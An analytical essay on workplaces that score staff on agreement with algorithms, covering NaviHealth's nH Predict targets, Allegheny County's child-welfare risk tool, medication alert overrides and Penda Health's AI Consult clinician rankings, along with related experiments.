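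Rewards can also affect what people choose to find out. Rand (2026), in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*, describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as lending officers and reviewed real requests for $10,000 loans. They could look at an explanation of why an AI rated one borrower as riskier than another, which might have revealed that race or gender played a part. They were most likely to skip the explanation when their bonuses depended on whether the loan was repaid. These bonuses didn't reward agreement with the AI, but they gave participants a financial reason to follow its recommendation, and participants apparently preferred not to learn anything that would make them uncomfortable about doing so.

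### Officials under automated review

Tennis offers rare evidence of how professionals adjust their decisions when a machine can overrule them. From 2006, players could challenge line calls and have the Hawk-Eye camera system settle them in front of the crowd. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, compared 109 matches played before the change with 589 after it. After the change, officials wrongly called balls "in" 8.6 percentage points more often when they landed up to 20 millimetres outside the line, and wrongly called balls "out" 4.1 percentage points less often when they landed just inside it.

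A wrong "out" call stops the rally, and once Hawk-Eye reverses it, the umpire must decide whether to replay or award the point, which can start another argument. Officials seem to have moved their threshold away from the mistake that would be more unpleasant to have exposed. This matches the derivation's result for cases where one kind of error is worse for the official than the other. Tournaments didn't adopt the system at random, so something else may have contributed to the shift. But within matches, officials' close calls also moved away from the kind of mistake that had just been overturned.

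Lee and colleagues examined more than four million baseball pitches from 2015 to 2026. In the first season of automated challenges, umpires' calls moved toward the system's strike zone by more than expected from the earlier trend, while their consistency mostly followed its existing upward trend. Umpires also adjusted their calls for a while after the system overturned one, but the adjustment didn't reliably last into the next game. The league introduced a new definition of the strike zone in the same season, so we can't attribute the whole shift to the threat of being overruled.

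Neither group of officials could see the machine's answer before making a call, so they had to watch the ball to agree with it. The tennis officials showed no sign of becoming less accurate overall. Both systems' answers were also close to the truth, whereas most agreement scores compare a reviewer with a fallible recommendation that is already on the screen. The officials therefore show that experts will shift their decisions to avoid being overruled, but not that such a shift would be harmless in an office.

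### When being watched reduces agreement

Reviewers may agree with the model less often once a manager starts recording agreement. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) models workers who want to look skilled. Overriding the algorithm suggests that a worker has information the algorithm lacks, so less skilled workers override it even when they should follow it.

For *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), David Almog ran what may be the closest existing experiment to a randomly assigned agreement score. Almog paid 450 freelancers $10 each to categorise images. They gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. An HR specialist's assessment would help decide which 30% could return for double the pay. The specialist saw how accurate each worker had been and, for some workers, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer, and the workers knew this.

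Workers switched to the AI's recommendation 30.5% of the time when this was private and 26.2% when the specialist could see it, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. All of them knew the specialist had been told to look for people who would be accurate at the same AI-assisted task, so they had no official reason to hide their use of the AI. Telling them that the specialist had been assured of their good record didn't help.

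The workers' fear was reasonable. When Almog invited some of them back to rate other workers, they gave lower ratings for following the AI. Three additional switches to the AI's answer lowered a worker's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did, even though the raters' pay depended only on choosing accurate workers.

The workers got no reward for a high agreement score, and they assumed that one would look bad. In an office where managers have complained about overrides, reviewers would presumably assume that a high score looks good.

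## Two workplaces that measured staff against a model

NaviHealth, a company that manages nursing home care for insurers, gave its staff a written target for staying close to an algorithm's predictions. The child protection office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, set no numerical target that its staff knew of, but some of them still felt that they shouldn't disagree with its risk tool too often. The best evidence from NaviHealth is about the pressure on staff to agree with the algorithm. In Allegheny County, a technical fault also let researchers see whether staff noticed when the model was wrong.

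### What nH Predict predicts

Many older Americans get Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, through private plans known as Medicare Advantage. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days in a nursing home after a three-day hospital stay. Private plans are supposed to cover the same services, but they can review a stay in progress and stop paying once they decide the patient no longer needs daily skilled care. NaviHealth does these reviews for UnitedHealth Group, which bought it in 2020, and for other insurers, including Humana. UnitedHealth renamed the business Home & Community Care in 2024, according to *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* in Becker's.

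Much of what is publicly known about NaviHealth's targets comes from a 2023 series by Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT. The series, a Pulitzer Prize finalist, drew on internal documents and interviews with former employees, most of whom spoke anonymously.

A case manager using NaviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, enters the patient's diagnosis and other medical problems, then answers questions such as how much help the patient needs to get to the toilet. The software searches a database of six million past patients for similar people and estimates how much therapy the patient will need, how long they will stay, and what help they will need after leaving. For a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes, it estimated a stay of 17 days.

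That figure is a forecast based on how long other people stayed. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that some people leave nursing homes because they can't pay or have poor insurance. If so, the database would record a short stay for someone who needed a long one. Even a forecast that is right on average will be too short for patients who recover slowly. Under Medicare's rules, coverage depends on whether the individual patient still needs daily skilled care, which the forecast can't determine.

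It is therefore hard to say what would count as a wrong output. Predicting 17 days for someone who needs 25 is an ordinary forecasting error that does little harm if the nursing home uses it to plan a discharge. It becomes a wrong recommendation if the insurer treats day 17 as the day to stop paying. NaviHealth says it uses the tool only to plan discharges. It hasn't published any study of the tool's accuracy in practice.

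### Who can end a stay

Two groups of staff review each patient's stay. Case managers, whom the company calls care coordinators, are mostly nurses and therapists who gather records and talk to patients and nursing homes. Medical directors are physicians. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over the tool, says that a coordinator can approve more days but can't deny them. If a coordinator can't establish that the care is medically necessary, a medical director decides. NaviHealth had about 1,500 coordinators working on continued stays and 122 medical directors.

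The company says that medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and don't rely on nH Predict. It also says that coordinators use the tool to help decide when to review whether a patient still qualifies, though they make the final decision on the date. Even if no physician looks at the prediction, it can therefore affect when a stay comes up for possible denial.

UnitedHealth has argued that targets for coordinators can't show how medical directors reach their decisions, because coordinators don't deny care. But coordinators decide whether to approve more days or refer the case to a physician, and only a physician can deny them. A coordinator with a reason to shorten stays can therefore make denials more likely by referring more cases.

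A careful physician could still correct for this by reading the file and approving the extra days. Some former staff doubted that physicians did this. In 2021, employees complained that physicians had gone against their recommendations and cut off patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor told them that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing." A senior manager at NaviHealth told STAT that the company didn't know of these complaints and that it trains physicians to read all the documents in a case.

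### One extra day in a hundred

NaviHealth's target for 2022 was to keep patients' total days in nursing homes within 3% of the total nH Predict had projected. For 2023, the limit fell to less than 1%, according to a document of one case manager's performance goals. The company calculated the figure over a whole caseload, so if the algorithm predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay for 101 days between them.

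A single slow recovery could use up a lot of this allowance. LeadingAge, which represents nursing homes, told a Senate inquiry about a patient who the algorithm predicted would leave after 13.2 days, but whose prescription for intravenous medicine ran for another 16 days after that. If a typical prediction is 17 days, a case manager would need about 94 patients for their combined 1% allowance to cover those 16 days. Under the 3% target, about 31 patients would have been enough.

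This target adds up days instead of counting decisions as an override cap does, so a short stay can make up for a long one. Suppose the algorithm predicts 10 days for each of ten patients. If five stay for 5 days and five stay for 15, the total is the predicted 100, and the case manager meets the target even though every prediction was wrong. In principle, that leaves a lot of room for individual judgment, but a case manager deciding whether to support five more days for one patient can't count on another recovering early, so the safest way to meet the target is to follow the predicted date for each patient.

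The 2023 document also stated that the calculation included "short stays", in which a patient went back to hospital quickly or chose to recover at home. The 2022 document didn't mention them. If the company had previously left them out, including them would have made the target easier to meet, so the change from 3% to 1% may overstate how much stricter the target became. Counting short stays would also mean that a patient who became ill enough to return to hospital after three days could improve the case manager's figures.

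Even a case manager who made perfect decisions would often miss such a narrow target by chance. Suppose a case manager handles 500 patients a year, each with a predicted stay of 17 days, and gives every one exactly the care they need. If the predictions are right on average, but the number of days patients need varies around the prediction with a standard deviation of eight days, the case manager would exceed the 3% limit in about 8% of years and the 1% limit in about 32%. Over a batch of 27 patients, the size of one caseload that STAT described, the chance of exceeding the 1% limit would be about 46%. NaviHealth showed staff their results month by month, so luck may have accounted for much of what they saw.

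### What happened to people who missed it

Former case managers told STAT that they could be disciplined, and possibly fired, for missing the target, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. When a patient wasn't ready to leave on the predicted date, supervisors asked what the case manager could have done differently. Employees who repeatedly sought more days than the algorithm predicted said managers questioned whether they needed retraining.

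Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, is the only one of these former case managers STAT named. NaviHealth fired her in 2023 after putting her on a performance plan. She said the reasons included missing the length-of-stay target and missing paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her workload, so nobody outside the company can tell whether she would have kept her job if she had met the target.

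The company replied that it doesn't use nH Predict to make coverage decisions or give employees incentives to use it to deny care. A spokesperson said that the 1% target was based on company-wide data and was one of several performance measures. The spokesperson added that if a case manager missed the target, supervisors would look more closely at the reasons, but they wouldn't apply it to an individual patient or judge an employee on it alone.

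Some of the documents support this. A staff presentation also reported how many patients each case manager handled per day and what share of them they met in person. But a measure can affect behaviour without being the only one. If it is one of five in a rating, a worse result still lowers the rating unless another result offsets it. The "closer look" also burdens the employee, much like the awkward meeting in the threshold derivation. In its reply, the company doesn't deny that the target existed, and the 2023 document listed it among an individual's goals.

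The documents are strong evidence that NaviHealth compared its case managers with the algorithm. The evidence about how harshly the company treated those who missed the target is weaker, because it comes from a few former employees, one of whom had been fired. Several of these employees told STAT that the tool helped them understand what patients would need, and they objected only to how managers used it.

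### Conformity and cost-cutting

Every day a patient spends in a nursing home costs the insurer money. A 2022 paper by UnitedHealth executives reported that NaviHealth saved more than 20% per episode of care, and STAT put UnitedHealth's annual savings at several hundred million dollars or more. A manager who cared only about costs and had no particular faith in algorithms would also have wanted staff to keep stays short.

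Former staff's accounts of managers questioning lengths of stay are almost entirely about unexpectedly long ones. If NaviHealth had wanted agreement for its own sake, managers would have questioned unexpectedly short stays just as closely. NaviHealth also restricted care in ways that didn't depend on the length-of-stay prediction. Until November 2023, its rules stopped front-line staff from approving rehabilitation for most people who lived permanently in nursing homes. Staff had to send those requests to physicians, and one current and one former employee said the physicians usually denied them. The company said these cases were complex enough to need a physician and disputed that physicians almost always denied them.

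The algorithm still seems to have had an effect that a plain instruction to cut costs would not have had, because it gave managers a separate number for every patient that looked like a medical finding. A training document told staff that if a nurse argued a patient wasn't safe to leave, they should explain that the projection was based on similar patients nationwide, adjusted for severity, and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" A NaviHealth spokesperson said the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay, but it also left the nurse to prove the prediction wrong.

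Shorter stays aren't always worse. Most patients would prefer to be at home, where the risk of infection is lower, and nursing homes have financial reasons to keep people longer than necessary. One former case manager supported the algorithm for this reason. The number of days NaviHealth saved therefore doesn't measure how many patients left too early.

### Appeals as a measure of error

A patient who thinks payment stopped too soon can appeal to an outside contractor, which reviews the case. Appeals are one of the few ways to find out whether a denial was wrong. According to former case managers, NaviHealth also counted appeals. Lynch said a supervisor told her that her appeals were high and asked whether she was finding out why patients appealed. Another said that after a patient won, a supervisor had her request new medical records immediately so the company could restart its review. She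 said the new review nearly always ended in another denial a few days later.

The company said it asks about appeals to improve its services. It also said it may issue a second denial because something has changed, such as the installation of a wheelchair ramp, or because it disagrees with the contractor. If the former employees are right, though, extra days counted against a case manager, and so did a patient's appeal of a decision to refuse them. The easiest way to avoid both was to persuade the patient to leave on the predicted date.

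The best-known statistic about nH Predict, its "90% error rate", is weak mainly because very few patients appeal. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, traces the figure to the complaint in the lawsuit. It is the share of appealed denials that were overturned, and according to the complaint only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, of 10,000 patients with a denial, 20 would appeal and 18 would win, but we wouldn't know how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. People presumably appeal more often when they have a good case, so 90% is probably too high for denials as a whole. The figure also covers the company's final decisions and doesn't directly measure how accurately the algorithm predicts the length of a stay.

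A case manager's mistake was much more visible when a stay ran too long than when it ended too early. The monthly figures included every extra day, whether or not the patient needed it, but a stay that ended too early usually didn't show on anyone's record.

### The Senate inquiry and the Lokken lawsuit

In October 2024, the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on how Medicare Advantage insurers deny care after a hospital stay. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites the report's finding that UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth Group's insurance business, more than doubled its denial rate for such care after it began using NaviHealth and nH Predict in 2019.

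A rise that large needs an explanation, but it doesn't show what the algorithm did, because UnitedHealthcare brought in NaviHealth's staff, procedures and software at the same time and any of them could have caused the increase. UnitedHealth Group also points out that the Senate report covered several other tools, including one for automatic authorisation.

The lawsuit is named after Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Two families sued in November 2023, and others have joined them since. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed two claims based on the insurance contract to continue. Under the contract, "clinical services staff" and "physicians"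 would make decisions about care. The plaintiffs say an algorithm made them instead, which UnitedHealth denies.

This question is narrower than whether the human review was good. Even if UnitedHealth showed that a physician signed every denial, a reader would still not know whether the physicians would have noticed a bad prediction or whether the target had affected which cases reached them.

The court case may still produce better evidence about the target than has been available so far. In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins rejected UnitedHealth's argument that case managers' performance measures were irrelevant because only medical directors deny care. The court ordered the company to hand over documents going back to November 2017 on performance, pay and discipline for its post-acute care coordinators, including medical directors who make recommendations. It refused to order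 the disciplinary records of every NaviHealth employee. The period starts before UnitedHealthcare began using nH Predict, so the plaintiffs may be able to see whether ratings and penalties changed when the tool was introduced. They could also check whether staff who exceeded the predicted days received worse ratings than otherwise similar colleagues.

By late 2026, no court had decided whether nH Predict replaced human judgment, or whether the case could proceed on behalf of all affected patients. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all those patients, and expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may have changed, because on 1 September Elkins let UnitedHealth amend its defence, gave the plaintiffs' experts until 14 October and asked both sides to propose new deadlines (U.S.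 District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026). Georgetown Law's list of filings shows another scheduling order on 18 September. A trial before December 2027 therefore looks unlikely.

### Allegheny County's risk scores

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in 2016. When someone calls the county's hotline to report possible child abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether to recommend an investigation, and a supervisor reviews the recommendation. The tool searches county records about the family and produces a score from 1 to 20. A high score means the children resemble others whom the county later removed from their homes. For the highest scores, the default is to investigate, and staff need a supervisor's approval to do otherwise.

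The county had no obvious savings comparable to NaviHealth's, because a higher score creates more work for its investigators. Any pressure to agree with the tool is therefore easier to separate from pressure to spend less.

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed 13 call screeners and supervisors and watched some of them work. Staff described monthly meetings where managers discussed cases in which staff had overridden the tool. Nobody knew of a limit on overrides, but some believed too many would look bad. Some said they had gone along with a score they disagreed with.

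Without a stated limit on overrides, a cautious screener might have overridden the tool much less often than managers would have accepted. Managers may not have had a limit in mind. They could have held the meetings for a good reason, to learn why staff disagreed with the tool, and still have given staff the impression that they should disagree less.

The workers had good reasons to disagree with the score. They heard the caller's account and could judge how serious and recent the danger was, but the score relied on administrative records. Screeners were also often more concerned with whether the child was safe now, while the tool estimates whether the county will remove the child within two years. A trivial complaint might get a high score if the family had a long history in county records, and an alarming call might get a low one if the family had none.

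Thirteen people in one office are enough to show that some staff felt this pressure and how it affected them, but not how often it changed a decision. Kawakami and colleagues had no record of what each screener privately believed before agreeing with a score, so nobody can count the cases in which staff agreed against their own judgment.

### Did workers notice wrong scores?

The county's own figures suggest that staff weren't afraid to disagree with the tool. From 2016 to 2018, it reported that decisions agreed with the tool 61% of the time. If all the others were overrides, the override rate was 39%, which is far from automatic acceptance. That rate isn't precisely comparable to the override rates discussed earlier, because a score in the middle of the scale doesn't clearly recommend either answer, so the result depends on where the county set the cutoff.

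A high override rate could also come from staff who disagree at random. A technical fault made it possible to check this. For a time after the launch, the software miscalculated some of its inputs, so screeners saw scores that were too high or too low for some families. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the displayed scores and the staff's decisions.

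They found that staff had changed their decisions after the tool arrived, so they weren't ignoring it. But staff were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong than when it was right, even for high scores, where not investigating required a supervisor's approval. Staff didn't have to know about the fault to do this, because they could hear the allegation and look up the family's history. A score of 19 might have seemed odd for a family whose file contained very little.

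The fault worked somewhat like seeded errors, but it happened accidentally and in real cases, so staff had no reason to behave as if they were taking a test. Even the corrected score only estimated the chance that the county would remove a child, so a screener's disagreement with it could be right, just as disagreement with a miscalculated score could be wrong. The results show that screeners overrode the tool more often when it had made a calculation error, but not what share of children in danger they identified.

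*Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County's Child Welfare Office* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), an evaluation for the county, also gives reasons to doubt that the tool was determining screeners' decisions. It compared decisions before and after the launch and found a modest improvement in identifying children who needed further help. It found no evidence that screeners had become more consistent, as they should have if everyone had been following the same score. However, the evaluation judged accuracy partly by whether the agency went on to open a case, which is also the agency's decision.

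### How people can override often and still feel pressure

In signal detection terms, De-Arteaga and colleagues found evidence of sensitivity during the fault, since staff could partly tell wrong scores from right ones. The workers Kawakami and colleagues interviewed described a change in their criterion, meaning how sure they had to be before they would override a score. A person can be good at recognising bad scores and still let some through because of what a manager might say.

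Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that screeners look at 1,000 referrals and privately disagree with the tool about 450 of them. They override it in 390 cases and go along with it in the other 60 to avoid attention. The override rate is 39%, the same as the county's, and a manager could reasonably cite it as proof that staff feel free to disagree. But 60 families got a decision that the screener thought was probably wrong.

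The harm depends on which cases staff stop overriding. If the penalty for overriding is small, these will mostly be close calls. Suppose that in those 60 cases the screeners were on average 60% sure that the tool was wrong, and that their confidence matched how often they were right. Overriding would have led to 24 wrong decisions and agreeing led to 36, so the pressure added 12 wrong decisions in 1,000. If the penalty were large enough to make them agree in 60 cases where they were 90% sure the tool was wrong, it would add 48 wrong decisions.

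The average may also hide differences between people. If half the staff override 70% of scores and the other half override 8%, the office's override rate is 39%. The second group might feel a great deal of pressure, and the first group very little. Frequent overriding may also have come first, and managers may have begun to discuss overrides because there were so many.

Timing could also explain part of the difference. The 61% figure and the fault both date from the tool's early years, and the interviews took place later. Staff may have felt freer to override the tool when it was new and everybody expected problems. Comparing override rates before and after the monthly meetings began would help settle this, especially if the county also checked whether staff became less likely to reject scores that were badly out of line with the family's file.

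*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) estimated what would have happened if the county had followed the tool automatically. The disparity between the rates at which it investigated reports about Black and white children would have been 20%, compared with 9% under the decisions staff actually made. The accuracy results were mixed and depended on the measure used, so the smaller disparity doesn't prove that each override was correct. But a manager who pushed concurrence from 61% towards 100% would have moved the county closer to the larger disparity, and the change would have counted as an improvement in concurrence.

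## Clinical decision support: high override rates and pressure to agree

In Allegheny County, staff may have overridden their risk tool in as many as 39% of cases. Doctors override some kinds of computer warnings more than twice as often. Researchers have checked those overrides against patients' records for more than 20 years, so medicine has unusually good evidence about whether the doctors were right.

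*Clinical decision support* is software that advises health workers about a particular patient. The older kind applies fixed rules. When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks the order against the patient's allergies, other medicines, age and kidney function, and shows a warning if a rule matches. The doctor can change the order or override the warning, often by picking a reason from a list. The newer kind uses AI models trained on data. Some analyze scans, some estimate whether a patient is developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), and some are large language models that check a clinician's notes for mistakes.

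A rule-based alert appears only when the software finds a possible problem, while an AI that reads scans usually gives an answer for every scan. If doctors overrode 90% of the AI's answers, either the AI would be useless or the doctors would be ignoring it. But a 90% override rate for drug alerts might only mean that the software issues alerts too readily. The override rate also leaves out dangerous prescriptions that set off no alert.

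### How often doctors override medication alerts

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. More recent figures from single hospitals are near the top of that range. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, report that doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92% of 7,098 drug interaction warnings in 2020. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts between 2019 and 2021, all of them for interactions the software had classed as very severe.

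Some of these overrides aren't really disagreements. In Medina, the two most common reasons doctors gave were that they would monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27.1%) as recommended. So in about 60% of overrides, the doctor kept the drug but said they would take the precaution in the alert. The log records these as overrides and doesn't show whether the doctor followed through.

### Whether the overrides were right

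To judge whether an override was appropriate, researchers usually have pharmacists or doctors read the patient's record and apply criteria the team agreed on in advance. In the studies Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides that were appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

Nanji and colleagues carried out one of the largest of these studies. Fierce Healthcare's *Alert fatigue, overrides remain a safety threat* reports that in it, 1,718 outpatient clinicians in the Boston area received more than 157,000 alerts and overrode 52% of them, and that 53% of the overrides were appropriate. The review by Poly and colleagues breaks the results down by type of alert.

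| Type of alert | Share that clinicians overrode | Share of overrides that were appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77.4% | 92% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% |
| Cheaper or preferred drug available | 85% | 57% |
| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% |

Clinicians overrode allergy and kidney alerts at nearly identical rates, but they were usually right to override the allergy alerts and usually wrong to override the kidney alerts. The hospital should probably remove many of the allergy alerts and persuade clinicians to take the kidney alerts more seriously.

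In *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides*, Wong, Amato and colleagues (2018) had two independent reviewers judge 2,448 overrides in six intensive care units. The reviewers found 81.6% of them appropriate. Harm or potential harm from a drug followed 16.5% of inappropriate overrides and 2.74% of appropriate ones. At those rates, inappropriate overrides account for more than half of the harmful or potentially harmful events, though they were less than a fifth of all overrides.

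Poly and colleagues give the override rate in that study as 88.5%. If we apply both percentages to 1,000 alerts and treat every appropriate override as a case where the alert was wrong, clinicians accept 115 alerts and override 885, 722 of them appropriately and 163 inappropriately. At most 278 alerts were worth following (the 115 accepted and the 163 inappropriately overridden), so clinicians who made no mistakes would still have overridden at least 72%. The clinicians in this example followed at most 41% of the useful alerts (115 of 278). Poor alerts therefore explain most of the overrides, but clinicians still missed most of the useful alerts.

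Alerts were even worse elsewhere. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* reviewed 382 cases of 20 medication alerts that doctors often overrode. The alert was clinically relevant in only 28 cases (7.3%). A doctor who never made a mistake would have overridden the other 92.7%. The researchers chose these alerts because they expected them to be poor, so the figure doesn't apply to all the hospital's alerts.

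At the teaching hospital with the 88.2% override rate, pharmacists reviewed some of the overrides and recommended a change in only 3.2% of them. The software compared drugs over too long a period and did not account for patient data such as ECG measurements. One combination of two blood thinners accounted for half of all alerts. A doctor who has dismissed the same pointless warning many times may well dismiss a useful one out of habit, which hospitals call alert fatigue.

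Whether an override is appropriate is also a matter of judgment. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined interaction alerts in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, over the same three years as Nanji and colleagues' study. Researchers selected the 62 clinicians who overrode most often and judged 68.2% of a sample of their overrides appropriate. In Nanji and colleagues' study, the figure for interaction alerts was 12%. The samples differed, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap between clinicians in the same area, so the criteria probably differed too. Reviewers within each study agreed closely, but this shows only that they applied the same criteria consistently.

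### How clinicians respond to right and wrong AI advice

Experiments with AI tools can measure the catch rate and the false override rate directly. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and 9 physicians accepted or rejected a language model's advice on 21 fictional patients. They accepted 50% of the incorrect recommendations and rejected 16.5% of the correct ones. They earned points for correct decisions and found out after every case whether the advice had been right, so they had no reason to agree with advice they thought was wrong.

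Participants trusted the incorrect advice about 0.8 points less on a seven-point scale but still accepted half of it. A hospital that surveyed its staff might therefore conclude that they were suitably wary of bad advice even though they often followed it. The results may not carry over to a real clinic because participants came from a paid online panel, nobody verified their credentials, and more than half of the advice was wrong, an error rate no clinic would tolerate for long.

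Wrong AI advice also lowered accuracy in other experiments. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), accuracy fell by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40% of the time when it didn't. If the AI tended to be wrong about harder cases, some of that gap would have appeared without the AI's advice.

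In working clinics, the bigger problem may be that staff ignore good advice. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses AI Consult, a tool in which OpenAI's GPT-4o checks the clinician's notes during a visit. A green mark means no concern, a yellow one offers optional advice, and a red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can leave the decision unchanged. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran a randomised trial of the tool from April to July 2025 with 103 clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*).

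An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and rated 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and about 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the panel considered 71.6% of their decisions unjustified. The override rate is 23% if partial compliance counts as agreement and 80% if it counts as an override, so a manager could report either figure.

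The trial didn't show that following the advice more often would have made patients healthier. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others, a difference that wasn't significant after adjustment. Failures were rare enough that the trial could have missed a small benefit, and clinicians used only some of the advice, which may have reduced any benefit.

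### Agreement without influence

A clinician can also agree with an AI most of the time and gain almost nothing from its advice. Besides the heart-tracing and endoscopy experiments, Campagner and colleagues analysed an experiment in which 12 radiologists read 120 knee MRI scans and another in which 7 orthopaedists read 12 spine X-rays. The AI was correct about 80% of the time in both. The two groups agreed with it at nearly identical rates, but the advice had very different effects.

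| | Knee MRI | Spine X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 71% | 72% |
| Answers that changed after the AI's advice | 6% | 24% |
| Wrong answers among the agreements | 9% | 4% |
| Influence index | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Odds of being right with the AI, relative to without it | 1.06 | 2.00 |

The influence index measures how much closer people moved to the AI's answers after seeing them, corrected for chance agreement. It was zero for the MRI scans. The radiologists were right 79% of the time before they saw the AI's answer. If each scan has two possible answers and the radiologists' errors were unrelated to the AI's, the two would have agreed on about 67% of scans even if the radiologists had never seen the AI's answers. Most of the 71% agreement can therefore be explained by both usually being right.

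When the radiologists were initially wrong and the AI was right, they kept their own answer about seven times as often as they switched. A hospital that judged the AI by how often radiologists agreed with it could count it as a success even though it had changed very few diagnoses. The X-ray result comes from only 84 readings, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

### A clinic network that ranked its clinicians

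Penda Health, a healthcare provider, scored clinicians on whether they acted on an AI's advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in the months before the randomised trial, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians and tracked their "left in red" rate, the share of visits that ended with a red alert still unresolved. Clinicians could lower the rate by changing whatever the AI had objected to, so a lower rate counted as more agreement with the AI.

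In the first month, clinicians often left red alerts unresolved. Penda's leaders reviewed the alerts, found them generally good and began a campaign to get clinicians to act on them. They told each clinician their own rate and which tenth of their peers it put them in. They also publicly recognised people who used the tool well and had respected colleagues coach the others.

Penda also ran the AI invisibly for clinicians who didn't have access to it, which showed how many of their visits would have ended in red. Both groups started at 35–40%. The rate then fell to 20% for clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% for the others. Physicians who didn't know which group a visit came from rated a sample of the records. During the campaign, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. In the month before the campaign, the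 reductions were 6% and 4%, too small to distinguish from chance.

The Penda study is the best evidence for scoring clinicians on agreement, but the ranking may not have caused much of the improvement. Penda also made the software faster and adjusted its alerts over the same period, and coaching might have worked without a score. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

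The physicians' ratings give some idea of how good a measure the left-in-red rate was. The physicians found diagnostic errors in 46.2% of visits where the AI's final rating of the diagnosis was red and 20.5% where it was green. For treatment, they found errors in 68.1% of red visits and 33.6% of green ones. For the choice of tests, the rates were 29.4% and 30.7%, so there was little reason to push clinicians to clear red alerts about tests. Since a third of the treatment plans that ended in green contained an error, a clinician could get a perfect score and still make many treatment errors.

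By the end of the study, at least a tenth of the clinicians with the tool had a left-in-red rate of zero. This could reflect excellent care or a habit of changing whatever the AI flagged. Because the AI had access only to the notes, a clinician could also clear some alerts by writing more, without treating the patient any differently. Nothing in the study suggests that clinicians did this on purpose, but the score gave them a reason to. The clinicians with the highest rates got worse again towards the end, which suggests that the ranking did little for those who most needed to change.

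The randomised trial that followed added no incentives to use the tool. The two studies can't settle whether clinicians then went back to ignoring alerts, because one counted visits that ended in red and the other counted clinicians' responses to individual alerts.

### Nurses and sepsis alerts

The evidence about pressure on nurses comes mostly from nurses themselves. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* recounts a Wall Street Journal interview with Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California. When an alert flagged a patient for sepsis, Beebe was sure it was wrong and thought the algorithm hadn't accounted for the patient's leukaemia. She said hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol after an alert unless a physician approved an override.

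Scientific American describes a similar case. A charge nurse told Adam Hart, an emergency nurse, to give a patient intravenous fluids because of an AI sepsis alert. Hart refused because he had noticed a dialysis catheter, which meant the patient's kidneys were failing and the fluid could end up in her lungs. A physician overheard the argument and ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead. Hart believes this prevented a life-threatening complication.

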